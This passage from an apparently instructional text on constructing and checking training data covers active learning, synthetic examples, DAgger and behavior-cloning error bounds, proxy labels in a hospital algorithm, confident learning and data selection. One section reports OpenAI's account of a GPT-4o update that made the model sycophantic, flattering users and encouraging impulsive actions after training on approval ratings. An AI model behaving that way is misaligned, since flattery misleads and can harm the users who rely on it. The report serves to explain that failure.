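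The resulting corpus is also harder to use for other purposes. Kanganis and Keith cite earlier work in which data selected for one model did not reliably help its successor. If the builder always labels the most uncertain inputs, the others can never be selected, so reweighting the data cannot recover the true proportions. The builder needs a separate random sample to estimate them, such as the 200 sentences that Kanganis and Keith labelled first.

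### Writing artificial examples

The company could also ask its staff or a language model to write 200 tickets about stolen accounts with disputed charges. This is quick and can produce combinations that have not yet occurred. The instruction already specifies the label, but someone still has to check that each ticket's text matches it. Olmo 3's developers filled a gap this way by simulating calls to tens of thousands of software tools.

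Artificial examples may differ from real ones in ways unrelated to the label. If all 200 invented tickets are calm and well spelled, a learner may send calm, well-spelled complaints to Security and miss panicked ones that belong there. Invented tickets also contain only the variations their author thought of. It is safer to alter real tickets than to write new ones from scratch, and to test the result only on real tickets.

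It takes less work to use real text and assume its label. Before they labelled their transcripts, Kanganis and Keith needed a practice dataset in which three-quarters of the examples contained no opinion. They filled it up with randomly chosen sentences from *New York Times* articles, assumed these contained no opinion, and read 20 of them to estimate how often the assumption was wrong.

### Adding rules by hand

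Reiter describes a simple case in which examples and rules work well together. Software that writes English has to choose between "a" and "an". The obvious method is to count which one appears more often before each word in a large corpus, where "an apple" is far more common than "a apple". This avoids writing a rule for every word, but it can fail on phrases like "an £80 meal" and on words in quotation marks. The choice depends on the first sound after the article, and a reader says "eighty" before "pounds" even though the pound sign is written first. A hand-written rule that skips the sign and uses the number will cover every amount, including those that no corpus contains.

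This works because the software can easily recognise a currency sign. A stolen account is harder to recognise because customers describe it in many ways, so a rule would miss some cases and catch others by mistake. Where a rule does fit, its errors are easy to repair. Further training can change how a deep learning system behaves, so Reiter's view that undesirable behaviour in such a system is effectively impossible to fix is too strong as a general claim. But that training may also change the output for other inputs, while a rule about pound signs affects only text that contains them.

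### Asking experts to revise the output

A builder who can't list the missing cases can run the system and show its output to experts. Reiter and colleagues did this for STOP and SumTime-Mousam, and found it very useful for unusual and boundary cases. For example, experts revised how SumTime-Mousam described days when the weather hardly changed. In STOP, an early letter contained the phrase "lots of good reasons for stopping". An expert wanted it to make clear that the smoker had selected these reasons in the questionnaire, so the wording became "It is encouraging that you have many good reasons for stopping".

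Experts also disagreed less when they revised texts than when they wrote them. Reiter and colleagues suspect this is because people revising a text mostly comment on things they are sure about. They suggest asking experts to ignore minor faults so each expert can get through more texts.

Revision can continue after the system is in use. One forecaster cut "SSE 23-28 GRADUALLY BACKING SE 20-25" to "SSE 23-28 GRADUALLY BACKING SE". The team could count this edit as two corrected words or numbers when evaluating the system, or use it as a new example of when to leave out a second wind speed that is similar to the first.

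The evidence for expert revision is qualitative, because Reiter and colleagues did not check its results separately, as they did for their other methods. They found that it led to local repairs rather than larger changes, though one STOP expert thought he could have proposed larger ones if someone had explained the system's reasoning to him. Experts can only correct the cases they see, so the builder should run the system on boundary values and unusual combinations as well as typical inputs.

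### Declining to answer

A system can also pass an input to a person instead of answering. Suppose the model misroutes 60 of the 2,000 tickets that arrive each day, and the company has clerks read the 100 about which it is least certain. If these include 40 of the 60 errors, 20 remain among the other 1,900 tickets, an error rate of about 1%. This takes the clerks' time, but their decisions also provide new labelled examples.

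This method has the same weakness as active learning. If the model confidently sends a stolen-account ticket to Billing, that ticket won't be among the 100. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly notes that having robots ask for help when an estimate crosses a threshold works only as well as the estimates. For the few cases where an error is very serious, the company might also use a crude rule, such as sending a person every ticket that mentions both a charge and a password.

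### When errors lead to new situations

So far, the model's answer to one ticket has had no effect on the next ticket, but in driving a car or holding a conversation, each action helps determine the next situation. Learning such a task from demonstrations is called imitation learning. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the demonstrations contain hardly any examples of getting back from the edge, and a learner that drifts there has little to imitate.

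Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the demonstrator reached, the learned rule makes an error with probability ε at each step. Until its first error, the learner is in just such a situation, so the probability that its first error comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case, it never recovers, and all T − t + 1 steps from there to the end cost 1. Adding up over every possible t gives

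expected extra cost ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The upper limit on the expected number of mistakes grows as εT², where ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 5 mistakes for a task of 100 steps and about 20 for one of 200 steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected numbers would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

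Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can compound in this way. The course notes *COMS 6998-4 Fall 2017* (2017) illustrate this with a game with two buttons. The correct button in each round depends on a picture and on the previous correct button. A player who knows the rule but has just pressed the wrong button will apply the rule as if that button had been correct, and will keep pressing the wrong button until a second mistake cancels the first.

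More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained software to steer a kart in a racing game on a track it could fall off. Extra laps by a human expert did not reduce falls because the laps were so similar. They also trained software to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planning program. The planning program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the software had no example of what to do when Mario was right up against one, and he often stayed stuck there.

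### DAgger

Ross and colleagues solved this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects examples in the situations that the learner itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the builder trains a first rule on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The learned rule performs the task, and the builder records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action that he or she would have taken there.
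4. The builder adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new rule on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the builder keeps the rule that does best in validation.

In the kart game, each round was one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. In the Mario game, Ross and colleagues got slightly better results when the expert sometimes took control in early rounds. Without this, much of the new data showed Mario stuck in the same place.

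DAgger changes what ε measures. It is now the learner's error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, so a low ε includes the ability to recover. Let u be the most that one error can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine that the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Each further step that the learner controls adds at most εu to the expected cost, so all T steps together add at most

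u × ε × T

This limit grows in proportion to T only if u stays small as the task gets longer, so the expert must be able to recover from an error in a few steps. If one error sends a car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the limit is again εT².

The guarantee also assumes that a single rule available to the learner does well in all the situations collected. A very simple rule might steer well in the middle of the track or recover well from its edge, but not both. And the training method must be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single rule chosen in hindsight.

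DAgger is a lot of work for the expert, who has to label every situation the learner reaches. The learner also has to make real mistakes, which is acceptable in a game but dangerous on a road. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds that when control keeps switching between the learner and the expert, the system can oscillate, and people find it hard to give useful corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert watches, takes over when the system enters an unsafe state, and hands back control once it is safe again.

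### When plain imitation is enough

A later result showed that demonstrations alone can work much better than the εT² limit suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied plain imitation with logarithmic loss, which language models also use in pretraining. Instead of counting errors, this loss adds up log(1/q) over all the steps, where q is the probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's actual choice. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

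shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The shortfall is how much less reward the learner earns than the demonstrator, R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of rules the learner can choose from, and n is the number of complete demonstrations. The bound does not include T, so with a million possible rules, 10,000 demonstrations, a maximum reward of 1 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.014 whether the task has ten steps or a thousand.

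The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. Until the learner and the demonstrator first disagree, they are in the same situation. The probability that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whether the learner or the demonstrator is in control. The learner loses at most R on a run where they disagree and nothing on any other run.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. If a builder knows only that the error rate per step is ε, the errors might be spread out so that a share εT of runs contains one, and each of those runs might go wrong from that point on. Foster and colleagues proved that logarithmic loss limits the share of runs that contain any error.

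The result depends on several conditions:

- One of the rules available to the learner must match the demonstrator's behaviour.
- The learner must use the same parameters at every step. If it learns a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows with T.
- The total reward must not grow with T. This holds for a mathematical solution that a grader marks right or wrong at the end. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger.

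Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the first two conditions, questioning the expert during training can't improve on this limit for some sets of rules. Learning is slower if the expert sometimes chooses differently in the same situation, and the number of demonstrations needed can then grow as T² when every step earns a reward.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when none of the available rules matches the expert, the error of ordinary next-token prediction, relative to that of the best available rule, grows with the length of the sequence. A more robust version can limit this ratio to roughly the sequence length, but no method of this type can do better.

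Mistakes in the demonstrations cause a different problem. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, considered an expert who acts at random with probability η at each step, and a learner that should match the expert without these mistakes. If η is 5%, only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations are free of random actions (0.95¹⁰⁰). They proved that the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. If the learner can instead ask the same expert about situations the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds grows only about as T². In their experiments on arithmetic and mathematical word problems, this approach did much better than plain imitation when the expert was noisy, and about as well when it was not.

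### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' argument works only if the learner chooses exactly the same action as the demonstrator most of the time. This is possible when the actions are words or buttons, but not when the action is a steering angle, because a learned angle will nearly always differ at least slightly from the demonstrator's. The learner then disagrees with the demonstrator at almost every step, and the limit on the shortfall is too loose to be useful.

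In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a learner's tiny errors can grow exponentially, even in stable systems, where the effect of a single disturbance soon dies away. In the tasks they constructed, the learner's error in use after T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times its error on the demonstrations, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

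The proof uses pairs of systems that the learner can't reliably distinguish using the demonstrations. The corrections that stabilize one system destabilize the other. A learner that copies the demonstrator closely will be wrong about one of the systems, and in that system each small deviation will lead to a slightly larger one.

This lower limit applies to simple learned rules, which respond smoothly to the current situation, keep no memory of earlier ones and add at most a fixed amount of noise. It also describes the hardest cases rather than typical ones. Foster and colleagues tested imitation on several tasks, including a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, where performance did not get worse over longer periods. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system itself is unstable, no method that relies on demonstrations alone can always avoid exponential growth in error.

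A builder can avoid the problem by changing the rule or the data. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that committing to several actions at a time is enough in stable systems, because the learner then reacts less often to its own small errors. For less stable systems, they add small random disturbances while the expert is in control. These cases are artificial too, but the demonstrations then include the expert's real recoveries from them.

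The second method requires an expert who can steady the system after a small disturbance, but nobody has to label the learner's own mistakes round after round. In one simulated running task, it did about as well as more elaborate methods that consult the expert repeatedly. In a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse, partly because the early learned rules performed so badly that the situations they reached were of little use. However, small disturbances only produce situations close to the expert's usual path. A kart would learn from them to correct a slight drift, but Mario probably would not learn what to do once he is standing against a wall.

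## Checking the examples against the desired output

Once the support company has enough tickets about stolen accounts, it still has to check their labels. Whether a label is right depends on what the company wants the software to do. If a clerk sent an intruder report to Technical because Security was closed, the label "Technical" is right for software that should predict where clerks send tickets, but wrong for software that should send each ticket to the team responsible for it.

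The company therefore needs written criteria before anyone checks a label. "Send tickets to the right team" is too vague to settle a dispute. A more useful rule is "A ticket goes to Security if someone other than the customer may have used the account, even if it also mentions a charge, and no matter who is on duty". Without such a rule, people tend to judge labels by the office's usual practice, which may itself be wrong.

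In *Does Quality Matter in Training Data?*, Reiter recalls telling a research group that software should learn from accurate, readable and effective texts. He thought this was obvious, but many of the PhD students had never considered the quality of examples. Reiter argues that the aim is usually to help readers, which some human texts do much better than others. Any human text would seem to qualify if the aim were to write as people do.

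Once the company has written its criteria, it can check whether its clerks' normal practice is what it wants, and whether individual labels contain slips, such as a wrong choice from the drop-down menu. These checks need different methods because clerks will usually correct a slip when they see one, but will explain an example of normal practice as how the office works, even when the company wants something different.

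### Finding out who produced the examples

Checking whether the outputs reflect normal practice starts with finding out who produced them and how. Reiter's *You Need to Understand your Corpora! The Weathergov Example* describes a corpus of forecasts from a US government weather website. Researchers used it in quite a few papers, most of which claimed to show how software could learn to write texts without hand-written rules for the subject. But Reiter thinks a rule-based program probably wrote most of the forecasts, perhaps with some human editing. Liang, the professor who had collected the corpus, agreed that this was likely. If so, the researchers had only recovered rules that someone had already written by hand.

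The computer-written forecasts in Weathergov could still be good. Reiter and others found in 2005 that readers preferred computer-written forecasts of this type to those of human forecasters, who had varying skill and little time. A company that only wants readable forecasts could reasonably train its software on Weathergov, but the texts are unsuitable for a researcher who wants to show that software can learn from human writers.

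### The missing time phrase

The main fault in the human-written forecasts behind SumTime-Mousam was a habit of the forecasters. When the wind changed steadily throughout a forecast period, they had to decide whether to say when the change would end. For a southerly wind rising from 10 to 20 knots over a day, they could write "S 8-12 RISING TO 18-22 BY MIDNIGHT" or leave out "BY MIDNIGHT".

They left out the time phrase in 33% of such cases, the most common choice. The next most common was "later", at 14%. Reiter and colleagues programmed their system to follow the most common choice, so it left out the phrase too. Experts who reviewed its forecasts said this was wrong. Without the phrase, readers have to remember when the forecast period ends.

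The team did not know why forecasters did this, but discussions with their managers suggested that haste was the reason. The weather simulation was constantly being updated and customers wanted forecasts based on the latest version, which left forecasters little time to write but did not constrain the software.

More forecasts of the same kind would have made the software more likely to learn to leave out the phrase. In a random sample of 20 such cases, there is about a 13% chance that "later" appears at least as often as no phrase. In a sample of 100, the chance is well below 1%. Testing the rule on other forecasts from the same people would not reveal the fault either, because leaving out the phrase would match the forecaster in about 33% of cases, while always writing "later" would match in only 14%.

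Reiter and colleagues argue that no choice of what to learn from the corpus, or of which features to consider, can solve this problem. Their figures suggest that a different choice could have hidden the problem in this case. If 33% of the forecasts had no time phrase, the other 67% had one, but they were divided among several phrases. Software that first decided whether to include a phrase, and then which one, would have included one. That would have been luck, because if greater haste had raised the share without a phrase to 60%, the same software would have learned to leave it out, so the team still needed someone who knew what readers wanted.

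Experts can also be wrong about their own practice. One meteorologist gave the team a spreadsheet with rules for when to mention a change in wind speed. The change had to be at least 5 knots if the final speed was between 15 and 40 knots, and at least 10 knots otherwise. But a rule based on changes in how fast the wind was rising or falling fitted the corpus better. The meteorologist agreed that this was probably a better approach, and said he had chosen his rule partly because it was easy to understand. Reiter and colleagues therefore recommend checking rules learned from a corpus with experts, and checking experts' rules against a corpus.

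### Medical costs in place of medical need

Reiter and colleagues thought that data for medical diagnosis probably met their conditions. However, medical records often contain something easier to measure than what software is meant to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

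Cost is a plausible stand-in for need because sicker patients generally receive more care. But it measures the care patients received, which can be less than they needed. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including barriers to access, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

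Researchers compared the software's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The software did not use race as an input.

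Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

But the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, the following year's costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A check for recording errors could have confirmed that every bill was accurate. The labels' error rate η could be zero if the desired output was cost and high if it was need.

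Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on two-thirds of the patients, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table shows the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label used in training | Their share of all costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
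| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label modestly affected how much cost or illness each model captured, but it nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

Human review did little to correct the problem. Doctors considered the scores alongside other information before enrolling patients, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. If patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, the share would have been 18.3%.

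Changing the label helped much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with one that combined health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

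The study shows that accurate medical records can still be incorrect examples, but it does not refute the claim about diagnosis, because this software predicted need rather than diagnosing disease. The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. But the gap also appeared in blood pressure readings and blood tests, so it does not depend only on recorded diagnoses.

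A builder can look for this problem by imagining two people who should get the same output and asking what could make their labels differ, which in this case would have been access to care.

### User approval in place of quality

Developers of language models often use people's approval as a stand-in for the quality of an answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. Its answers flattered users, but they also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

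The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

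OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged this kind of flattery, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured it. The model did well in the general tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had liked it. The trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had probably helped cause the problem. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch.

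The evidence about the cause is weaker here than in the hospital study. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe an experiment that changed only the signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings may have been one of several causes.

### Estimating the error rate from a sample

Slips are easier to measure than faults in normal practice. Someone can measure them by drawing a random sample of examples, judging each label against the written criteria and counting the errors. If the support company checks 300 of its 10,000 tickets this way and finds 12 wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 12/300, or 4%.

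The true rate may be higher or lower, so the company should also calculate a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend an exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For 12 errors in 300, it finds the lower limit, L, and the upper limit, U, that satisfy

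P(12 or more errors, if the true rate is L) = 0.025

P(12 or fewer errors, if the true rate is U) = 0.025

The computed values are about 2.1% for L and 6.9% for U, so the full corpus could plausibly contain about 210 to 690 wrong labels.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, called the Wald interval, gives

4% ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 300) = 1.8% to 6.2%

Klie and colleagues strongly advise against the Wald interval because it works badly near 0%, where the error rate of a good corpus should be. If the company checks 100 tickets and finds no errors, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the company had proved the corpus was perfect. The exact method gives an upper limit of 3.6%.

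Both calculations treat the 300 tickets as independent draws from a much larger corpus. If the sample is more than about a tenth of the corpus, the company should use a version of the exact method for sampling without replacement. It should also not count closely related labels as independent. For example, if annotators mark several names in each sentence, the checker should sample whole sentences.

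Error rates estimated from small samples have wide intervals. For a batch of 1,000 examples with a true error rate of 5%, Klie and colleagues calculate a margin of about 4 percentage points either way with a sample of 100, and 2.75 points with a sample of 200. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of the human-annotated datasets it examined came with an error rate. These rates averaged 8.27%, with a median of 6%, but almost all had very wide intervals.

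If the company only needs to decide whether a batch is good enough, it can use acceptance sampling, which comes from industrial quality control. Suppose it is happy with a 2% error rate but considers 5% unacceptable. It could check 230 tickets and accept the batch if no more than 8 are wrong. The chance of rejecting a batch with 2% errors would then be less than 5%, and the chance of accepting one with 5% errors would be less than 20%. Klie and colleagues found that checking examples one at a time and stopping as soon as the result is clear can halve the work compared with estimating the error rate.

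The overall error rate is a poor measure of label accuracy in rare cases. A random sample of 300 tickets will contain about three reports of stolen accounts, and if all three have the wrong label, they add only one percentage point to the error rate. The company needs a separate random sample of stolen-account reports.

Counting how often two clerks give the same tickets the same label can't replace checking the labels against the criteria, because clerks who share a wrong habit will agree with each other.

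### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

Checking a random sample measures the error rate but finds only the errors in that sample. If 4% of the other 9,700 tickets also have wrong labels, about 390 errors remain. Reading all 9,700 tickets at 30 seconds each would take about 81 hours. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to shorten this work by using a model's predictions to decide which labels people should check first.

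The company first divides its tickets into, say, four equal parts. It trains a model on three parts, uses it to predict labels for the fourth, and repeats this with a different part held out each time until it has predictions for every ticket. This method, called cross-validation, is useful because a model trained on a ticket may repeat the recorded label even if that label is wrong.

Here are nine invented tickets with the predicted probability of each label:

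| Ticket | Recorded label | Billing | Technical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. I was charged twice | Billing | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| B. Please send my invoice | Billing | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C. The payment page will not load | Billing | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| D. The app crashes | Technical | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| E. My report will not export | Technical | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| F. Another device keeps signing me out | Technical | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
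| G. The app shows the wrong price | Technical | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| H. Someone else is using my login | Security | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| I. I got a password email I did not request | Security | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Next, the company calculates a threshold for each label. This is the average probability that the model gives to a label on the tickets that have it:

- Billing: (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.60
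- Technical: (0.93 + 0.88 + 0.52 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.77
- Security: (0.50 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.40

A ticket probably belongs to a label if its probability for that label reaches the threshold. If it reaches the threshold for several labels, the method chooses the label with the highest probability. If it reaches the threshold for none, the method does not count the ticket.

Ticket C reaches only the Technical threshold, so its Billing label is suspect. Ticket F reaches only the Security threshold, so its Technical label is suspect too, even though the model gives Technical a slightly higher probability. The model generally gives Security low probabilities, so 0.44 is high for that label. Comparing each recorded label with the model's most likely label would have missed ticket F and flagged ticket I, whose label is correct.

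The company can now count the tickets by recorded and suspected label:

| Recorded label | Probably Billing | Probably Technical | Probably Security | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Security | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To estimate the total number of errors, the method scales each row up to include the uncounted tickets. One of the three counted Technical tickets looks wrong, which suggests about 1.3 errors among all four. Adding the one suspected error in Billing gives about 2.3 errors among nine tickets. In a real corpus, the company can also use the counts to see which labels people confuse most often and improve its instructions to clerks.

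Finally, the company ranks the suspect tickets for review. It scores each ticket by subtracting the highest probability among the other labels from the probability of the recorded label. Ticket C scores 0.10 − 0.85 = −0.75, and ticket F scores 0.52 − 0.44 = 0.08. Lower scores are more suspicious, so a person checks ticket C first.

### What confident learning misses

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after deliberately changing 20% of the training labels. Their default version found 86% to 88% of the changed labels, but about a third of the labels it flagged were correct. They then applied the method to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and checked a random sample of 500 flagged images. They found a real problem with 58% of the sample, including wrong labels, images that fitted several labels, and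 overlapping categories.

With this many false alarms, having a person check flagged examples is safer than deleting them automatically. However, Northcutt and colleagues moderately improved accuracy by automatically removing up to about 10% of ImageNet's training images.

Automatic removal can also reduce coverage, because an unusual example with a correct label may look like an error. In a set of product reviews, most of the flagged labels seemed wrong, but the method also flagged sarcastic reviews. One customer gave an album one star and wrote "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", but the model guessed five stars. If the builder deletes such reviews, the next model will have even fewer examples of sarcasm. Automatic removal can delete Feldman's once-seen examples too, whose labels a model may predict correctly only if it has trained on them.

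The theory behind confident learning assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an example's true label. Under this assumption, clerks would be equally likely to mislabel a clear report of a stolen account and an ambiguous one. Earlier studies of human labelling found that real mistakes often depend on the wording. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning finds in CIFAR-10 don't match the ones people recognise.

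The method's most serious weakness is that it misses systematic errors the model has learned. Suppose clerks habitually send reports of stolen accounts to Billing if the reports mention a charge, although they belong in Security. Of 50 such tickets, 49 went to Billing and one went to Security. The model learns this pattern and gives each ticket a 95% probability of belonging to Billing. If the Billing threshold is 90%, the method accepts all 49 wrong labels and flags the only correct one. A reviewer who follows the office's usual practice will then change that label to Billing.

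Confident learning would not have found the fault in the hospital software either, because costs were consistent with the patients' records. The method is useful for finding slips once someone has checked the normal practice. A random sample also gives a better estimate of the error rate than the flagged list, since Klie and colleagues warn that automatic searches for errors can give biased estimates.

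### Whether to keep fewer, better examples

If checking every example is too much work, the builder can follow Reiter's suggestion to identify the good writers and keep only their texts. He accepts in principle that a large corpus of mixed quality might be more useful than a small one of high quality, but he wants evidence based on readers' judgements. Measures of similarity to human texts would not be enough, because software can score well on them by copying poor writing.

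Keeping only good writers' texts removes faults peculiar to bad writers, but not habits that good writers share. If the best forecasters also left out time phrases when they were in a hurry, the software would still learn to leave them out. Keeping fewer writers can also reduce coverage. One of the SumTime-Mousam forecasters never wrote out low wind speeds such as 5 knots, and used phrases like "10 OR LESS" instead. A corpus of only his forecasts would contain no examples of how to write those numbers.

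Experiments on fine-tuning language models support selecting examples, but only with the right method. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected 10% of the examples did better than models trained on all of them in nearly every evaluation. The selection favoured examples that, when shown to a model as demonstrations, made a variety of difficult tasks easier for it. The researchers concluded that the full collections contained a lot of repetition and noise.

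Selecting examples can also make results worse. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested methods that chose up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million. Many recent methods did worse than random selection, and some got worse as the pool grew. The most consistent method chose examples using a model's internal representations of the text. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) found that choosing examples using a separate validation set worked better than random selection. The gain was small when the training and validation sets came from the same source, where random selection should already do well.

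*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) offers an explanation based on coverage. Pandia and colleagues tested five ways of selecting the examples that are hardest for a model, using two models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random selection was often as good or better. They then grouped similar examples into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the selected examples with its share of the full set. The more these shares differed, the less accurate the resulting model tended to be, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove poor coverage caused the lower accuracy.

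They also tried selecting one example from each cluster. On the question sets, this was about as good as random selection. They then tested it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a fine-tuning collection that covers many subjects:

| Test | All 50,000 examples | 5% selected for coverage | 25% selected for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.2% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 48.4% |
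| Programming (HumanEval) | 45.9% | 31.8% | 40.2% |

For general knowledge and reasoning, 2,500 well-spread examples were as good as the full 50,000, but for programming even 12,500 were not enough. A builder who tested only general knowledge and reasoning could throw away examples that the model needed for programming.

None of these experiments tests Reiter's advice directly. They select examples by difficulty, variety or usefulness to a model, and don't compare good writers with bad ones. Their results are also mainly benchmark scores rather than readers' judgments of whether the texts were helpful. Pandia and colleagues measure coverage against the collection they started with, so their method can't supply kinds of cases that the collection lacks.

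Their results give a builder a reason to check what a quality filter removes. If the support company keeps only its best clerks' tickets, it should count each kind of ticket before and after filtering. Suppose the filter removes 30% of all tickets but 90% of those about stolen accounts, because most of those arrive at night, when the best clerks rarely work. The company would do better to keep the night tickets and have someone from Security correct their labels.

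## Measuring and resolving inconsistency between examples

Checking labels one at a time won't show whether similar cases get similar outputs, because each label can be acceptable on its own. In the SumTime-Mousam forecasts, differences between acceptable styles produced a rule that none of the forecasters followed.

### Five consistent forecasters and one inconsistent rule

One of the first things Reiter and colleagues tried to learn from the forecasts was how to write wind speeds. They looked up the most common written form of each number, which was "5" for 5 knots and "06" for 6 knots. A forecast can use leading zeros throughout or not at all, but it shouldn't mix them. The counts for each forecaster explain the mixture:

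| Forecaster | Wrote "5" | Wrote "05" | Wrote "6" | Wrote "06" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F2 | 7 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| F3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 364 |
| F4 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 154 |
| F5 | 122 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| Not known | 4 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| All forecasts | 133 | 49 | 135 | 531 |

None of the five mixed the two styles. F3 and F4 always wrote the zero, and F2 and F5 never did. F1 also left it out, writing "8" rather than "08", but has no entries here because he never wrote out speeds as low as 5 or 6 knots.

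The forecasters differed in which speeds they mentioned as well as in how they wrote them, so the counts for 5 and 6 knots each mostly reflect one person's style. F3 always gave a number, even for light winds, but strongly preferred even numbers. As a result, F3 wrote 6 knots 364 times and 5 knots once, and supplied more than two-thirds of the "06" entries. F5 wrote 122 of the 133 "5" entries, because F5 was the only forecaster who both gave numbers for low speeds and had no preference for even numbers.

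A small change in the staff would have changed the rule. Without F5, "05" would have beaten "5" by 49 to 11, and the software would have used leading zeros for both numbers. If the team had instead given each forecaster one vote, leading zeros would have lost three to two.

Reiter and colleagues considered several ways to resolve the inconsistency. They could learn from one forecaster, but that would greatly shrink the corpus. They could learn one rule for all single-digit numbers. The combined examples for 5 and 6 knots would favour a leading zero by 580 to 268. They preferred to let the software's user choose whether to include the leading zero. To do this, they had to know who wrote each forecast, which many popular corpora don't record.

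### What a learner makes of conflicting outputs

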